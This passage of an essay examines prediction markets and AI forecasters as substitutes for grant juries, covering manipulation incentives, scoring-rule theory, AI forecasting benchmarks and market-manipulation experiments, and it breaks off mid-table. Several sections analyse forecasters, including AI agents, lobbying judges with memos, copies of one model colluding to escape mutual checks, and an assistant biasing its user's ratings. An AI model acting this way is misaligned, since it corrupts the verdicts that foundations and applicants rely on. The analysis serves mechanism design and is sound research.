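The last row uses the rate in Buterin's 2024 essay. At that rate, anyone who learns which item the judges are reading has a half-million-dollar incentive to contact them. Closing the market before the draw prevents new bets but leaves existing ones in place, so the foundation also has to keep the sample secret until the scores are in.

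Keeping the drawn proposals secret works less well against influence on the judges' general standards. Suppose a trader holds 1,000 tokens on each of 40 software proposals and publishes an essay that leads the panel to score software proposals 0.05 higher. The foundation will draw about four of the 40, so the essay would earn the trader about $200 even if the trader doesn't know which four.

### Traders who push in opposite directions

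If one forecaster can influence the panel, its opponents probably can too. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models this situation in a firm whose employees bet on whether a project will meet its deadline and can also help the project along or hold it back. Each additional bit of effort is harder than the last. In equilibrium, those who bet on success help the project and those who bet against it hinder it. A trader's position depends on how far their initial opinion is from the market's, so disagreement causes the interference here as well.

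These efforts partly cancel, which makes them wasteful, but they rarely cancel exactly. A given effort multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so it changes the probability most when the result is in doubt. Raising the odds by a fifth lifts a 50% chance to about 54.5%, but a 10% chance only to about 11.8%. If two traders are equally cautious and the price is below one half, the optimist's estimate is closer to one half than the pessimist's, so the optimist gains more from the same effort and tries harder. When the price is above one half, the pessimist tries harder. Together they make the likelier result somewhat less likely, but it always remains the likelier one.

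Under the attitude to risk that Ottaviani and Sørensen assume, the price remains a usable probability of success, given everything the traders know and do, so a foundation that checked its market only for calibration would find nothing wrong. The equivalent for a jury would be favourable memos from people who had bet high and hostile ones from people who had bet low. The jury might be better informed than if it had heard from nobody, but the balance of what it read would depend on who had money on the proposal.

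Manipulation can also harm people who never bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models bets that settle on an asset's market price, which a bettor can move by trading the asset. Doing so takes money from other bettors and makes the price less informative for everyone who relies on it. Influencing a panel's scores could similarly harm those who use them, including the applicants and the foundation.

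### Judges who bet

A judge with a bet can move the result through their own score, without persuading anyone. On a panel of ten, a judge who raises their score by 0.5 raises the average by 0.05 at no cost, and gains $50 if they hold 1,000 tokens. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) analyses an extreme case in which two judges, Alice and Bob, decide everything. Each has a private impression of the item, good or bad. Alice trades first, Bob may trade after her, and then both vote 0 or 1. The average vote settles the market. If Bob has not traded, he votes honestly.

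In the Brier version of this market, the price starts at 0.5 and each trader earns the improvement in accuracy over the previous price. Suppose Alice raises the price to 0.75. Bob can infer that she will vote 1, because any other vote would hurt her bet. If he also votes 1, the average is 1, and he earns 0.25² = 0.0625 by moving the price there. If he votes 0, the average is 0.5, and he earns the same amount by moving the price back. At a slightly lower price he would earn more by agreeing with her, and at a higher price he would earn more by opposing her, so she stops at 0.75, the highest price at which he has no reason to oppose her. When he agrees, they together earn the most the market maker can lose, with three quarters going to Alice and one quarter to Bob. They can do this without communicating, and neither vote has to match what the voter thinks of the item.

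The price is informative only if Bob is very unlikely to trade. If Alice is 75% confident that Bob's impression is good, he has to be more than 95% likely to stay out of the market. Even then, Alice may vote against her own impression to match her guess about Bob's, so the price predicts a distorted verdict. Chakraborty and Das sketch a version with additional honest voters who never trade. Each bettor then has less control over the result, but the same two kinds of equilibrium remain.

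The obvious remedy is to ban judges from betting, but a ban is hard to enforce when accounts are anonymous, and some platforms have not tried one. Chakraborty and Das give the example of Augur, a blockchain betting platform whose "reporters" could bet on markets that their own votes would settle.

### Paying forecasters to do no harm

An organiser could instead look for a payment rule that never makes interference profitable. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) note in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* that a market on terrorist attacks might reward someone for committing one, and that a company's internal market on a product launch might reward sabotage. They identify all the proper scoring rules that avoid such rewards. They also prove that, in the worst case, the organiser pays a multiple of what an ordinary mechanism would cost, and that this multiple grows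 in proportion to the number of agents. Intuitively, any one agent could do the damage alone, so each needs its own reward for refraining.

A company that wants its product to launch can discourage sabotage by giving its forecasters a share in the launch. This solution is harder to use with a jury, because the foundation wants scores that nobody has influenced, whether they are high or low. If it paid forecasters more whenever the panel approved a proposal, they would have less reason to sabotage proposals but more reason to lobby for them.

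### Steering what gets judged

Forecasters can profit without approaching the judges if their forecasts determine which items are judged. The lone forecaster with two proposals did so by disparaging the one that was harder to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. An intensive care unit asks for a patient's chance of dying with and without extra care, then chooses between them. For one type of patient, the chance is 20% with extra care and 90% without it. The outcome without extra care is easier to predict, with a Brier uncertainty of 0.09 against 0.16. A forecaster that optimizes only for accuracy therefore does best by claiming that extra care would raise the chance of death above 90%. The unit then withholds the care, and 90% of these patients die. This matches the forecast for no extra care, which is the only forecast anyone can check.

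Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is unavoidable with one forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. The problem also arises in markets, where a trader gains by steering the decision towards the option whose market forecast is most wrong.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's forecasts are a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If the trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, the bets on solar become void and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar,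 which the trader thinks is the worse choice, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honest reporting the best strategy for each forecast only if it chooses by a lottery, like the one described earlier, that gives every option some chance. They compare the organiser to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question from each exam. Students will neglect any question that the assistant never grades. A uniformly random spot check meets this requirement, which is a strong argument for using one. The guarantee covers traders who consider only their current forecast. A trader who expects another turn may still gain by misleading the others first and correcting them later.

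The remedy for steering the selection also raises the reward for influencing the judges. If the foundation gives an unpromising proposal a 1% chance of a verdict and multiplies the payments on it by 100, a trader with 1,000 tokens in effect holds 100,000 once the draw selects it. A shift of 0.05 is then worth $5,000. The proof by Chen and colleagues does not cover this, because their experts can affect the future only through their predictions.

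*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) avoids the lottery by asking one expert for a recommendation and paying that expert, in effect, with shares in the recommended project. This aligns the expert's choice with the organiser's. But if a jury's verdict determines the shares' value, an expert with 1,000 shares has the same reason to lobby the jury as a trader with 1,000 tokens.

### Setting forecasters against each other

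Hudson's solution lets the decision-maker pick the best-looking option every time, if at least two forecasters compete. Each forecaster's payment is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. The decision-maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses as it would if it knew the true probabilities, and that every forecaster is honest about the chosen option.

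The payments between A and B already have this form, so the earlier choice between two proposals, with approval chances of 0.5 and 0.25, illustrates the theorem if both forecasters know those chances. A lone forecaster gained by reporting 0.2 for the first proposal. With a rival, a verdict that is easier to predict improves both scores equally, so A earns nothing from it.

The lie also no longer changes the foundation's choice, because B still reports 0.5. The foundation sends the first proposal to the panel, and A expects to pay B $9 for being off by 0.3. If A instead exaggerates the second proposal's chance to 0.6, the foundation picks that one, but A expects to pay $12.25. If both forecasters report 0.2 for the first proposal, either can expect to collect $9 by switching to the truth.

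Hudson shows that among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve the result. If the foundation averages the forecasts, the theorem still holds for two forecasters, but it can fail for three or more, because one honest forecaster may not be able to raise the average enough to get a good proposal chosen. Acting on the most favourable forecast also has a drawback, because when forecasts contain errors, the highest of many will usually be too high.

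The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but in practice forecasters know different things. Suppose A's squared error averages 0.01 on software proposals and B's averages 0.09, while they do equally well on everything else. A expects $8 from each software proposal the panel judges and nothing from other proposals, so it has a reason to steer software proposals towards the panel. B has a reason to steer them away, but their efforts may not cancel out. Hudson leaves the theory of this case to later work.

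The theorem also doesn't cover memos, because Hudson's forecasters can change the outcome only by changing the decision-maker's choice. While A and B agree, neither gains from moving the verdict, but A can create a disagreement on purpose. If A can raise the panel's score by d and B does not expect it, A does best to report d above the honest forecast and then raise the score. This earns A 100d² dollars, or 25 cents for a shift of 0.05 and $4 for a shift of 0.2. At 1,000 times the stake, the same shifts earn $250 and $4,000.

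Running both agents on the same model helps with one assumption, since copies have much the same information, but it weakens the competition between them. If both copies overrate a proposal by 0.3, neither pays the other, so the payments don't reveal the error. The proof also depends on one forecaster profiting by switching to the truth while the other keeps lying. Copies may reason alike, and a copy that expects the other to switch too expects no profit from switching.

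Collusion is simpler still, because A and B's payments to each other cancel whatever they report. One operator who owns both accounts can therefore misreport for free, and even a slight interest in an applicant makes this worthwhile. With an independent third forecaster, C, the operator can lose money by misreporting. If A and B report 0.2 for the first proposal and C reports 0.5, the foundation follows C, who expects to earn $9 while A and B expect to lose $4.50 each. C offers less protection against exaggeration. If the operator has a client behind the second proposal, both accounts can report 0.6 and get it in front of the panel at an expected cost of only $12.25 in total.

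### Rank and reputation

Many forecasters compete for a place on a leaderboard rather than a payment for each forecast. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) distinguishes the accuracy a platform tries to measure from the reward its forecasters pursue. Ranking forecasters can make these two goals very different.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example in which two forecasters compete for one prize by predicting one event. One forecaster thinks the event has a probability of 0.8, and her rival reports 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports anything above 0.9, she wins if it does happen, which she considers 80% likely. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score but quadruples her chance of winning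 the prize. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found the same tendency to exaggerate in a model where forecasters are paid for accuracy and receive a bonus for coming first.

Some competitors submit the forecast most likely to win instead of their honest estimate. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, and then "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". A forecaster ranked on jury verdicts could do the same, and the foundation would then not receive the forecaster's honest estimate. This does not always make the combined forecast worse. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which a simple average of such strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones,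 though they note that better ways of combining forecasts usually beat simple averages and can make use of honest reports.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can make honesty strictly best in every case. Such a contest has a finite number of possible winners, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some dishonest reports must do as well as honest ones. They solve this with a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is one half plus half the difference between her score and the other's, where a score is 1 minus the squared error. In the example above, the forecaster estimates her chance of winning at 50.5% if she honestly reports 0.8 and 49.4% if she reports 0.95.

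The odds in this lottery are so even that the wrong forecaster often wins. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but ten verdicts are far too few for that. On the ten scores in the 100-proposal example, where A's total error was a third of B's, A would win the prize only about 56% of the time.

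Ranked prizes also change the break-even condition, because a small shift in one score can decide who comes first. Suppose first place is worth $10,000 in future business and A is nearly level with B. A memo that raises A's chance of finishing first by two percentage points is worth $200, even if it moves one score by only 0.01.

A reputation built over many rounds should discourage such memos, because its owner has something to lose. But the owner can lose no more than the cost of building another reputation. Suppose an agent with a good record earns $20 a round more than a newcomer, and a new account needs 30 rounds to build an equally good record. Exposure then costs the operator at most $600, however long it had planned to stay. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected penalty is at most $60, which would not deter an operator from a memo worth $500 after the draw.

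An operator can prepare replacement accounts in advance. If it opens 1,024 accounts and gives each a different sequence of ten yes-or-no forecasts, one is certain to have a perfect record, and the operator can abandon the rest. An entry fee for every account makes this expensive. The foundation can also hold a deposit until well after the verdict, so the operator risks losing money that it cannot recover by switching to a new account.

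Even a permanent identity deters only influence that somebody detects. A's unnoticed memo on proposal 31 improves its record. If the foundation weights forecasters by the inverse of their Brier scores, A's weight rises from three times B's to 3.6 times, which gives A more say over the 90 proposals that no judge will read.

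## Tests of how well AI predicts human verdicts

Forecasts can stand in for judges only if they are accurate. An early test of their accuracy used human forecasters. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and made a first estimate of how likely it was to be true. Nineteen people interested in forecasting then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. After they had submitted their forecasts, she drew eight of the ten claims at random and researched them.

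The organisers scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, so a perfect score is 0. The group's average forecast scored −0.5, about the score for giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving a 5% chance, so the group predicted her considered opinion much better than she did. A second group, hired through a crowdwork site, also scored about −4, but its members did not know whose opinion they were predicting.

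The better forecasts cost about 20% more per claim than asking Van Nostrand directly. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might have been worth the money. Before Van Nostrand started, the organisers gave her the sources and models from the forecasters' comments, with their predictions and opinions removed. Reading this material may have made her conclusions easier for the forecasters to predict. She saw the forecasts only after making her own estimates, and she didn't change any of her estimates afterwards.

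### A grant round

In 2025 Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software, ran a contest in which eleven entrants used models to predict how a $1.5 million grant round would divide its money among projects. Gitcoin's *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that they had 36 hours between the close of applications and the first donations. The three most accurate entrants shared $10,000.

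The contest measured error by squaring the gaps between predicted and actual funding, averaging them and taking the square root. The top three entries had errors of 0.016, 0.0173 and 0.018, and the worst had an error of 0.034. An executive at Pond, which holds the submissions, said random guessing would score about 0.04. If these figures are fractions of total funding, as seems likely from their size, the winner's typical error was about $24,000 per project.

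Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. The winning models relied mostly on how many people had given to a project, how much each had given in past rounds, and how much attention the project attracted. A forecast that repeated each project's share of the previous round might also do well, but Gitcoin doesn't report that comparison. Totals from many donors are probably easier to predict than individual jurors' opinions, which models have to predict in the Deep Funding contests.

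Gitcoin suggests that organisers could use the winning model's allocation if fake accounts distort a round, and could investigate projects that receive far more than the models predicted. But a model trained on earlier rounds would reproduce any manipulation in them, and a project may receive more than predicted only because donors learned something new. Gitcoin concedes that it has no settled way to choose between the model's allocation and the donors', so organisers might pick whichever favours people they know.

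### Sixteen films and one judge

In March 2026, Kleros, which runs a blockchain-based arbitration service, tested distilled human judgment with real money (*16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*, 2026). Traders predicted how Clément Lesaege, its chief technology officer, would rate 16 films if he watched them. A rating of 65 meant he liked the film more than 65% of the films he had rated. His past ratings were public on Criticker, a film-rating site. He would watch only five of the films: the three with the highest market prices, one picked at random and one he chose himself.

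Kleros published the results in *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026). The market had 113 traders. For comparison, Kleros recorded Criticker's general ratings and two sets of ChatGPT forecasts. One set came from Lesaege's own account, which held his rating history, and the other was made without that history.

| Film | Chosen by | Lesaege's rating | Market | Criticker | ChatGPT without history | Lesaege's ChatGPT |
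|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Angry Men | Market | 27 | 71 | 79 | 90 | 30 |
| Bacurau | Market | 30 | 67 | 62 | 83 | 55 |
| Alien | Market | 23 | 70 | 86 | 88 | 55 |
| Judge Dredd | Chance | 37 | 54 | 24 | 45 | 57 |
| Demolition Man | Lesaege | 76 | 61 | 46 | 69 | 61 |

The average error was 32 points for the market, 38 for Criticker and 19 for Lesaege's ChatGPT. Kleros reports an average error of about 42 for ChatGPT without the history, but the five forecasts in its table have an average error of 39. Kleros calls the market's lead over Criticker "a real signal, not noise", but the market was closer on only three of the five films. Guessing 50 for every film would have given an average error of 22, lower than all of these except Lesaege's ChatGPT.

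The forecasters who had only public information also put the films in the wrong order. The market, Criticker and ChatGPT without the history each misplaced films by an average of 2.4 ranks. That is the largest average error possible with five films, and a random order would average 1.6. Lesaege's ChatGPT was off by an average of 0.6.

The way Kleros picked the films made the market look less accurate, because the highest of many uncertain estimates are usually too high. The market's errors were 44, 37 and 47 points on its three highest-priced films, and 17 and 15 on the other two. The average error of 32 points is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on all 16 films. Kleros picked only Judge Dredd at random, and one film is too few to estimate that accuracy. The large errors on the highest-priced films still matter to a foundation that funds the proposals with the highest forecasts, because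 it would face the same problem.

Lesaege suggested another reason for the overestimates. He tends to remember and rate films he liked, so an average film scores below 50 when compared with the films on his list. In the second round, he chose all the candidate films himself, which may make his ratings easier to predict but gives the judge more control over the test.

The error of 19 is harder to interpret. The simplest explanation is that Lesaege's ChatGPT had access to his history, since the same product did about half as well without it. But Kleros describes these forecasts as the work of "Clément, combined with an AI tool", so his own expectations may have contributed. An assistant can also affect what its user expects from a film, and Kleros does not report whether Lesaege saw the forecasts before he rated the films. A foundation would have the same difficulty interpreting forecasts from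 an AI model that helps its panel read proposals, because the model would have unusually detailed information about the judges and unusual influence over them.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. The researchers judged the proposals before the models made their predictions, so the models could not influence them.

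The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. From these scores, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had rated one at least two points above the other and was strongly confident in both scores. A model is right if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

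The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. If the 92 pairs were independent, a coin flip would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 tests, so this is barely better than chance. That range should probably be wider, because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. None of the other models was distinguishable from chance.

Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77%. They got this figure by comparing the chosen researcher's preferences with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four more to discuss it. One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

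Some of the models' errors look correctable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Examples of the researchers' past choices helped some models but not others. Models given the examples often looked for techniques a particular researcher liked, which could help them predict that researcher's choices without improving their judgment of research.

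### Forecasting world events

AI forecasters do much better on world events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of the ten best AI bots with ten professional forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, and by 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The professionals did better on 64% of those 99 questions, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on another test, although the human forecasts it used date from 2024.

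*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) sets a harder standard by comparing five AI agents with prices on the betting site Polymarket. Each agent made about 350 yes-or-no forecasts over 50 rounds. Agents submitted each forecast in a coded form that nobody could read or alter, then revealed it after the deadline, so they could not copy each other. The best agent had a Brier score of 0.1945, slightly better than the market's 0.1995. That difference could easily be luck, and confirming an edge of that size would take about 5,600 forecasts.

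These agents could look up the market's price, so even a weak forecaster could do well by copying it. *The copier line* (2026) reports that 442 of 527 entrants on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none did demonstrably better. A grant panel's private opinion has no market price to copy unless somebody opens a market on it, and a new market with few traders may be a poor guide, as in the Kleros trial.

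Bets on whether scientific findings will replicate are an intermediate case, because forecasters have to assess research, as a grant panel does, but a new experiment settles the bet. In April 2023, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues ran prediction markets on 30 studies, five from each of six fields (*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, 2026). The 97 human participants were researchers. The automated traders were simple programs trained on 402 earlier replications, not language models, so the results are weak evidence about current AI.

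In each market, the price represented the chance that the study would replicate. The table gives the average error, which is the distance between the price and the result (1 if the study replicated, 0 if it didn't). Always forecasting 0.5 would give an error of 0.5.

| Field | Programs and people | Programs only | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 0.386 | 0.480 | no market |
| Economics | 0.411 | 0.452 | 0.414 |
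| Sociology | 0.424 | 0.472 | 0.536 |
| Education | 0.488 | 0.458 | no market |
| Marketing | 0.490 | 0.430 | no market |
| Psychology | 0.523 | 0.528 | 0.378 |

The mixed markets had a slightly lower error overall than the programs alone, 0.454 against 0.470. In the three fields that also had a market for people only, people did slightly better without the programs. The programs priced all 30 studies as more likely than not to replicate, and 17 did. Using 0.5 as the cutoff, the mixed markets predicted only 16 of the 30 outcomes correctly. People and programs were able to trade together, but the mixed markets' forecasts were not much better than guesses.

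### How disagreement limits accuracy

Experts' preferences are hard to predict partly because experts disagree. Before the discussions in *TASTE*, two researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time. A simple model shows what this means for a forecaster. Suppose each researcher independently shares the majority view of the profession with probability c. Two researchers then agree with probability

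c² + (1 − c)²

For this to equal 0.53, c has to be about 0.62. A forecaster that always knew the majority view would therefore match a given researcher only about 62% of the time. For the 77% agreement in the final test, the same calculation gives 87%, so an AI could score higher than the human 77%.

The 92 pairs are also unusually clear cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap in scores and strong confidence. A foundation also needs forecasts on close cases, including most grant decisions near the funding cutoff, where even an excellent forecaster may do little better than chance.

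Some disagreements are more predictable than others. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of them to one researcher misreading the proposal, which a forecaster could hardly foresee. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. A forecaster that knows the judge can learn these views, which may be why Lesaege's rating history was so useful. When the foundation appointed new judges, the forecaster would have to learn their views too.

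Averaging the scores of several judges makes a verdict more predictable. If individual scores have a variance of 0.09 around the general opinion, a forecaster who knows only that opinion would have an expected squared error of 0.09 when predicting one judge's score and 0.009 when predicting the average of ten independent scores. Accuracy scores from different panels therefore can't be compared without knowing how much the judges disagree.

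Small samples also make it hard to tell which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster knows the true chance of approval for every proposal, a rival is always off by 0.15, and approval is about as likely as rejection. A foundation would need about 275 yes-or-no verdicts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov. Numerical scores can reveal a difference with fewer verdicts, as in the 100-proposal example, but only if the panel scores consistently. Event forecasters can get hundreds of results from public markets in a few months, whereas each verdict takes a judge's time.

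### Why a good score can hide influence

As in the earlier anchoring example, a forecast that pulls the verdict towards itself gets a better score than it deserves. If it moves the judge a fraction w of the way, the error that anyone can observe is

(1 − w) × the error without influence

If the forecasts from Lesaege's ChatGPT had no effect on his ratings, its error of 19 measures how well it predicted his taste. If they moved his ratings 30% of the way toward the forecasts, the error without that influence would have been 27. If they moved his ratings halfway, it would have been 38, which is no better than Criticker's general ratings. Nobody measured the size of this influence, w, in the trial, so the score is compatible with all three cases.

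A judge who sees a forecast may still disagree with it. Lesaege posted the market's three highest estimates on social media before he watched those films, then rated each film at least 37 points below its estimate. The prices may still have raised his ratings a little, or he may have reacted against them. It is impossible to tell which from the published results, because he rated no comparable films without access to the prices.

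Kleros could have measured how much the forecasts influenced Lesaege by hiding them from him for a random half of the films. If errors varied as much as they did for his ChatGPT, Kleros would have needed about two dozen films in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the average error from 27 to 19.

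## Experiments on pushing market prices

The forecasters in these tests had little reason to want a wrong forecast, but a trader whose client has applied to the foundation might want one. If the foundation uses the market price in place of the panel's score, the trader can win the client a grant by raising the price, without influencing any judge. Economists have tested this kind of manipulation at racetracks, in laboratories and on betting websites, with conflicting results.

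### Why a manipulator might improve the price

People usually answer worries about manipulation by arguing that pushing a price away from the truth lets other traders profit by pushing it back. Suppose the panel would give a proposal 0.6 on average, but a trader can only learn this by spending $30 worth of time reading it. If the token trades at 58 cents, buying 1,000 tokens would earn about $20, which is less than the cost of reading, so nobody reads the proposal. If a manipulator then starts paying 70 cents, a trader who reads it and sells 1,000 tokens expects to earn $100, which more than covers the $30.

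*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price to be near some target, which the other traders are unsure of. These traders can correct for the push they expect on average, so the average target has no effect on the price. They can't correct for the unpredictable part, which adds to the profits of traders who know the true value. This gives more traders a reason to become informed, so greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate on average.

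The argument works only if someone can find out the true value and has enough money to act on it. The reward must also exceed the cost of the research, which is doubtful when the push is small.

### Early tests

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Colin Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at horse racing tracks and then cancelled them. The bets visibly moved the odds compared with those on similar horses he left alone. They drew slightly more money towards the chosen horses, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. In an earlier draft, Camerer (1996) concluded that bettors did not mistake the bets for information. The published version suggests that some did and others did not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

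*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that Camerer cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes and that their effect disappeared within about 20. Cancelling a bet removes its direct effect on the odds, so his experiment mainly tested whether other people would copy his bets. A manipulator who leaves the money in place can move the odds even if nobody copies the bet.

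Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets on two linked markets about the 2000 US presidential election and left their money in. Prices soon returned close to their previous levels. Fifteen bets are too few to rule out a small lasting effect, because election prices also move for other reasons.

In a laboratory market, the experimenter knows what the price should be. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) used an asset that would pay one of three amounts. They told half the traders one of the two amounts it would not pay and told the rest the second, so the traders' combined information revealed the payout. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew that these traders wanted to raise the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. In a later experiment, Oprea and colleagues paid manipulators for misleading people who watched the market, but the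 observers' predictions were no less accurate.

The manipulators in both laboratory experiments bore their own trading losses. All of them gained if the manipulation worked, so each would also have preferred to let the others pay for it.

### Manipulators with nothing to lose

Deck, Lin and Porter removed both restraints in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011). Eight traders bought and sold an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each had a private clue that was right two times in three. If six of the eight clues pointed to 100, someone who saw all of them would value the asset at 94. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes, under a payment scheme that rewarded them for reporting their beliefs honestly.

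In most periods of one session, a single manipulator joined the market. This person knew the true value, held a third of all the cash and earned money only when forecasters backed the wrong outcome, regardless of trading profits or losses. The other traders and the forecasters knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which periods.

Without manipulators, the average price correlated at 0.69 with the value implied by all the clues, or at 0.59 when traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Experienced forecasters did no better than chance, and beginners tended to back the wrong outcome.

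Manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their periods, even though they weren't trying to. When a manipulator was present, the ordinary traders lost 9% of their cash on average. Their losses all went to the manipulator, whose average return was therefore about 18%. Manipulators gained from other traders instead of subsidizing informed ones, probably because the manipulator was the best-informed person in the market. Someone pushing a proposal's price without knowing the panel's opinion would probably do worse, but a judge trading on their own verdict would have a similar advantage.

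The unfilled offers to buy and sell still contained some information, and the most successful forecasters relied on them more than on prices. A manipulator who knew this could place misleading offers too. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, so the damage could partly reflect the particular people who took part. They also designed the experiment to favour the manipulator, so it is good evidence that a market can fail but poor evidence of how often that happens.

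### Small pushes in 817 markets

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi ran an experiment on 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold, a website where users create markets and bet with a currency called mana. In each market, they randomly chose to buy enough shares to raise the price by five percentage points, buy enough to lower it by five, or do nothing. They skipped any market where moving the price this much would have cost more than 200 mana, or about $2 at the rate at which users could then convert mana into charity donations.

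The bets initially opened a gap of ten points between the markets pushed up and those pushed down.

| Time after the bet | Remaining gap | Share that had faded |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Sixty days after a single bet, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from about 2.9 to 8.2 points, so the average push had lost less than half its effect. Markets that had already settled by then showed no detectable effect on their prices, as expected, because the event itself decides the final price.

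Manifold's prices are generally well calibrated, so a foundation that checked only calibration could easily miss a few pushed prices among hundreds of others.

The push faded more in some markets than in others. In the first week, 47% of it faded in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% in the rest. The share was 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in those with fewer. It was 51% in markets with some trading in the day before the bet and 19% in those with none. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, and two of the three differences fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but all three are in the direction their model predicts.

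The pricing rule helps explain why small pushes last. On Manifold, a program sells shares from its own stock and sets the price by how many of each kind remain. Suppose the foundation uses the simplest version of this rule for a proposal with an expected score of 0.5. The program starts with 1,000 tokens that pay the score in dollars and 1,000 that pay one minus the score, so each costs 50 cents. Raising the price of the first kind to 55 cents costs a manipulator about $106. But the manipulator receives 201 of those tokens, worth an expected $100.50, and so expects to lose only about $5.

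That $5 is also the most that other traders can expect to earn by pushing the price back, which is too little to pay for much reading. A ten-point push would cost the manipulator about $21. Doubling the push roughly quadruples the reward for correcting it, so the subsidy argument is much stronger for large pushes than for small ones. Rasooly and Rozzi likewise suggest that their pushes lasted partly because they were small enough to keep prices plausible.

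Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment there with four-point pushes. They calculated in their registered plan that 110 markets would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect, assuming that half of the initial eight-point gap remained after a week. They spent an average of $15.72 on each market. After six days the gap was 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 7.5), so about 42% of it had faded. Manifold then closed most of these markets, which ended the experiment early. Manipulation was still possible with real money, but the sample is too small to show whether prices recovered faster.

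### Suspicion alone

Decision-makers also have to trust a price before they will act on it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, tested this with groups of eight traders and four managers. One of three possible states was true, and the traders jointly had enough information to work out which. They traded three assets, one for each state. The managers saw the prices and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 points if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it matched either of the other states, and earned 100 if the group kept the status quo.

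In some markets, two of the eight traders would earn 1,000 points if the managers adopted a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, the researchers told everyone whether these manipulators were present. In the other half, they told the managers and ordinary traders only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators.

| | Highest price was on the true state | Votes that followed the highest price |
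|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% |
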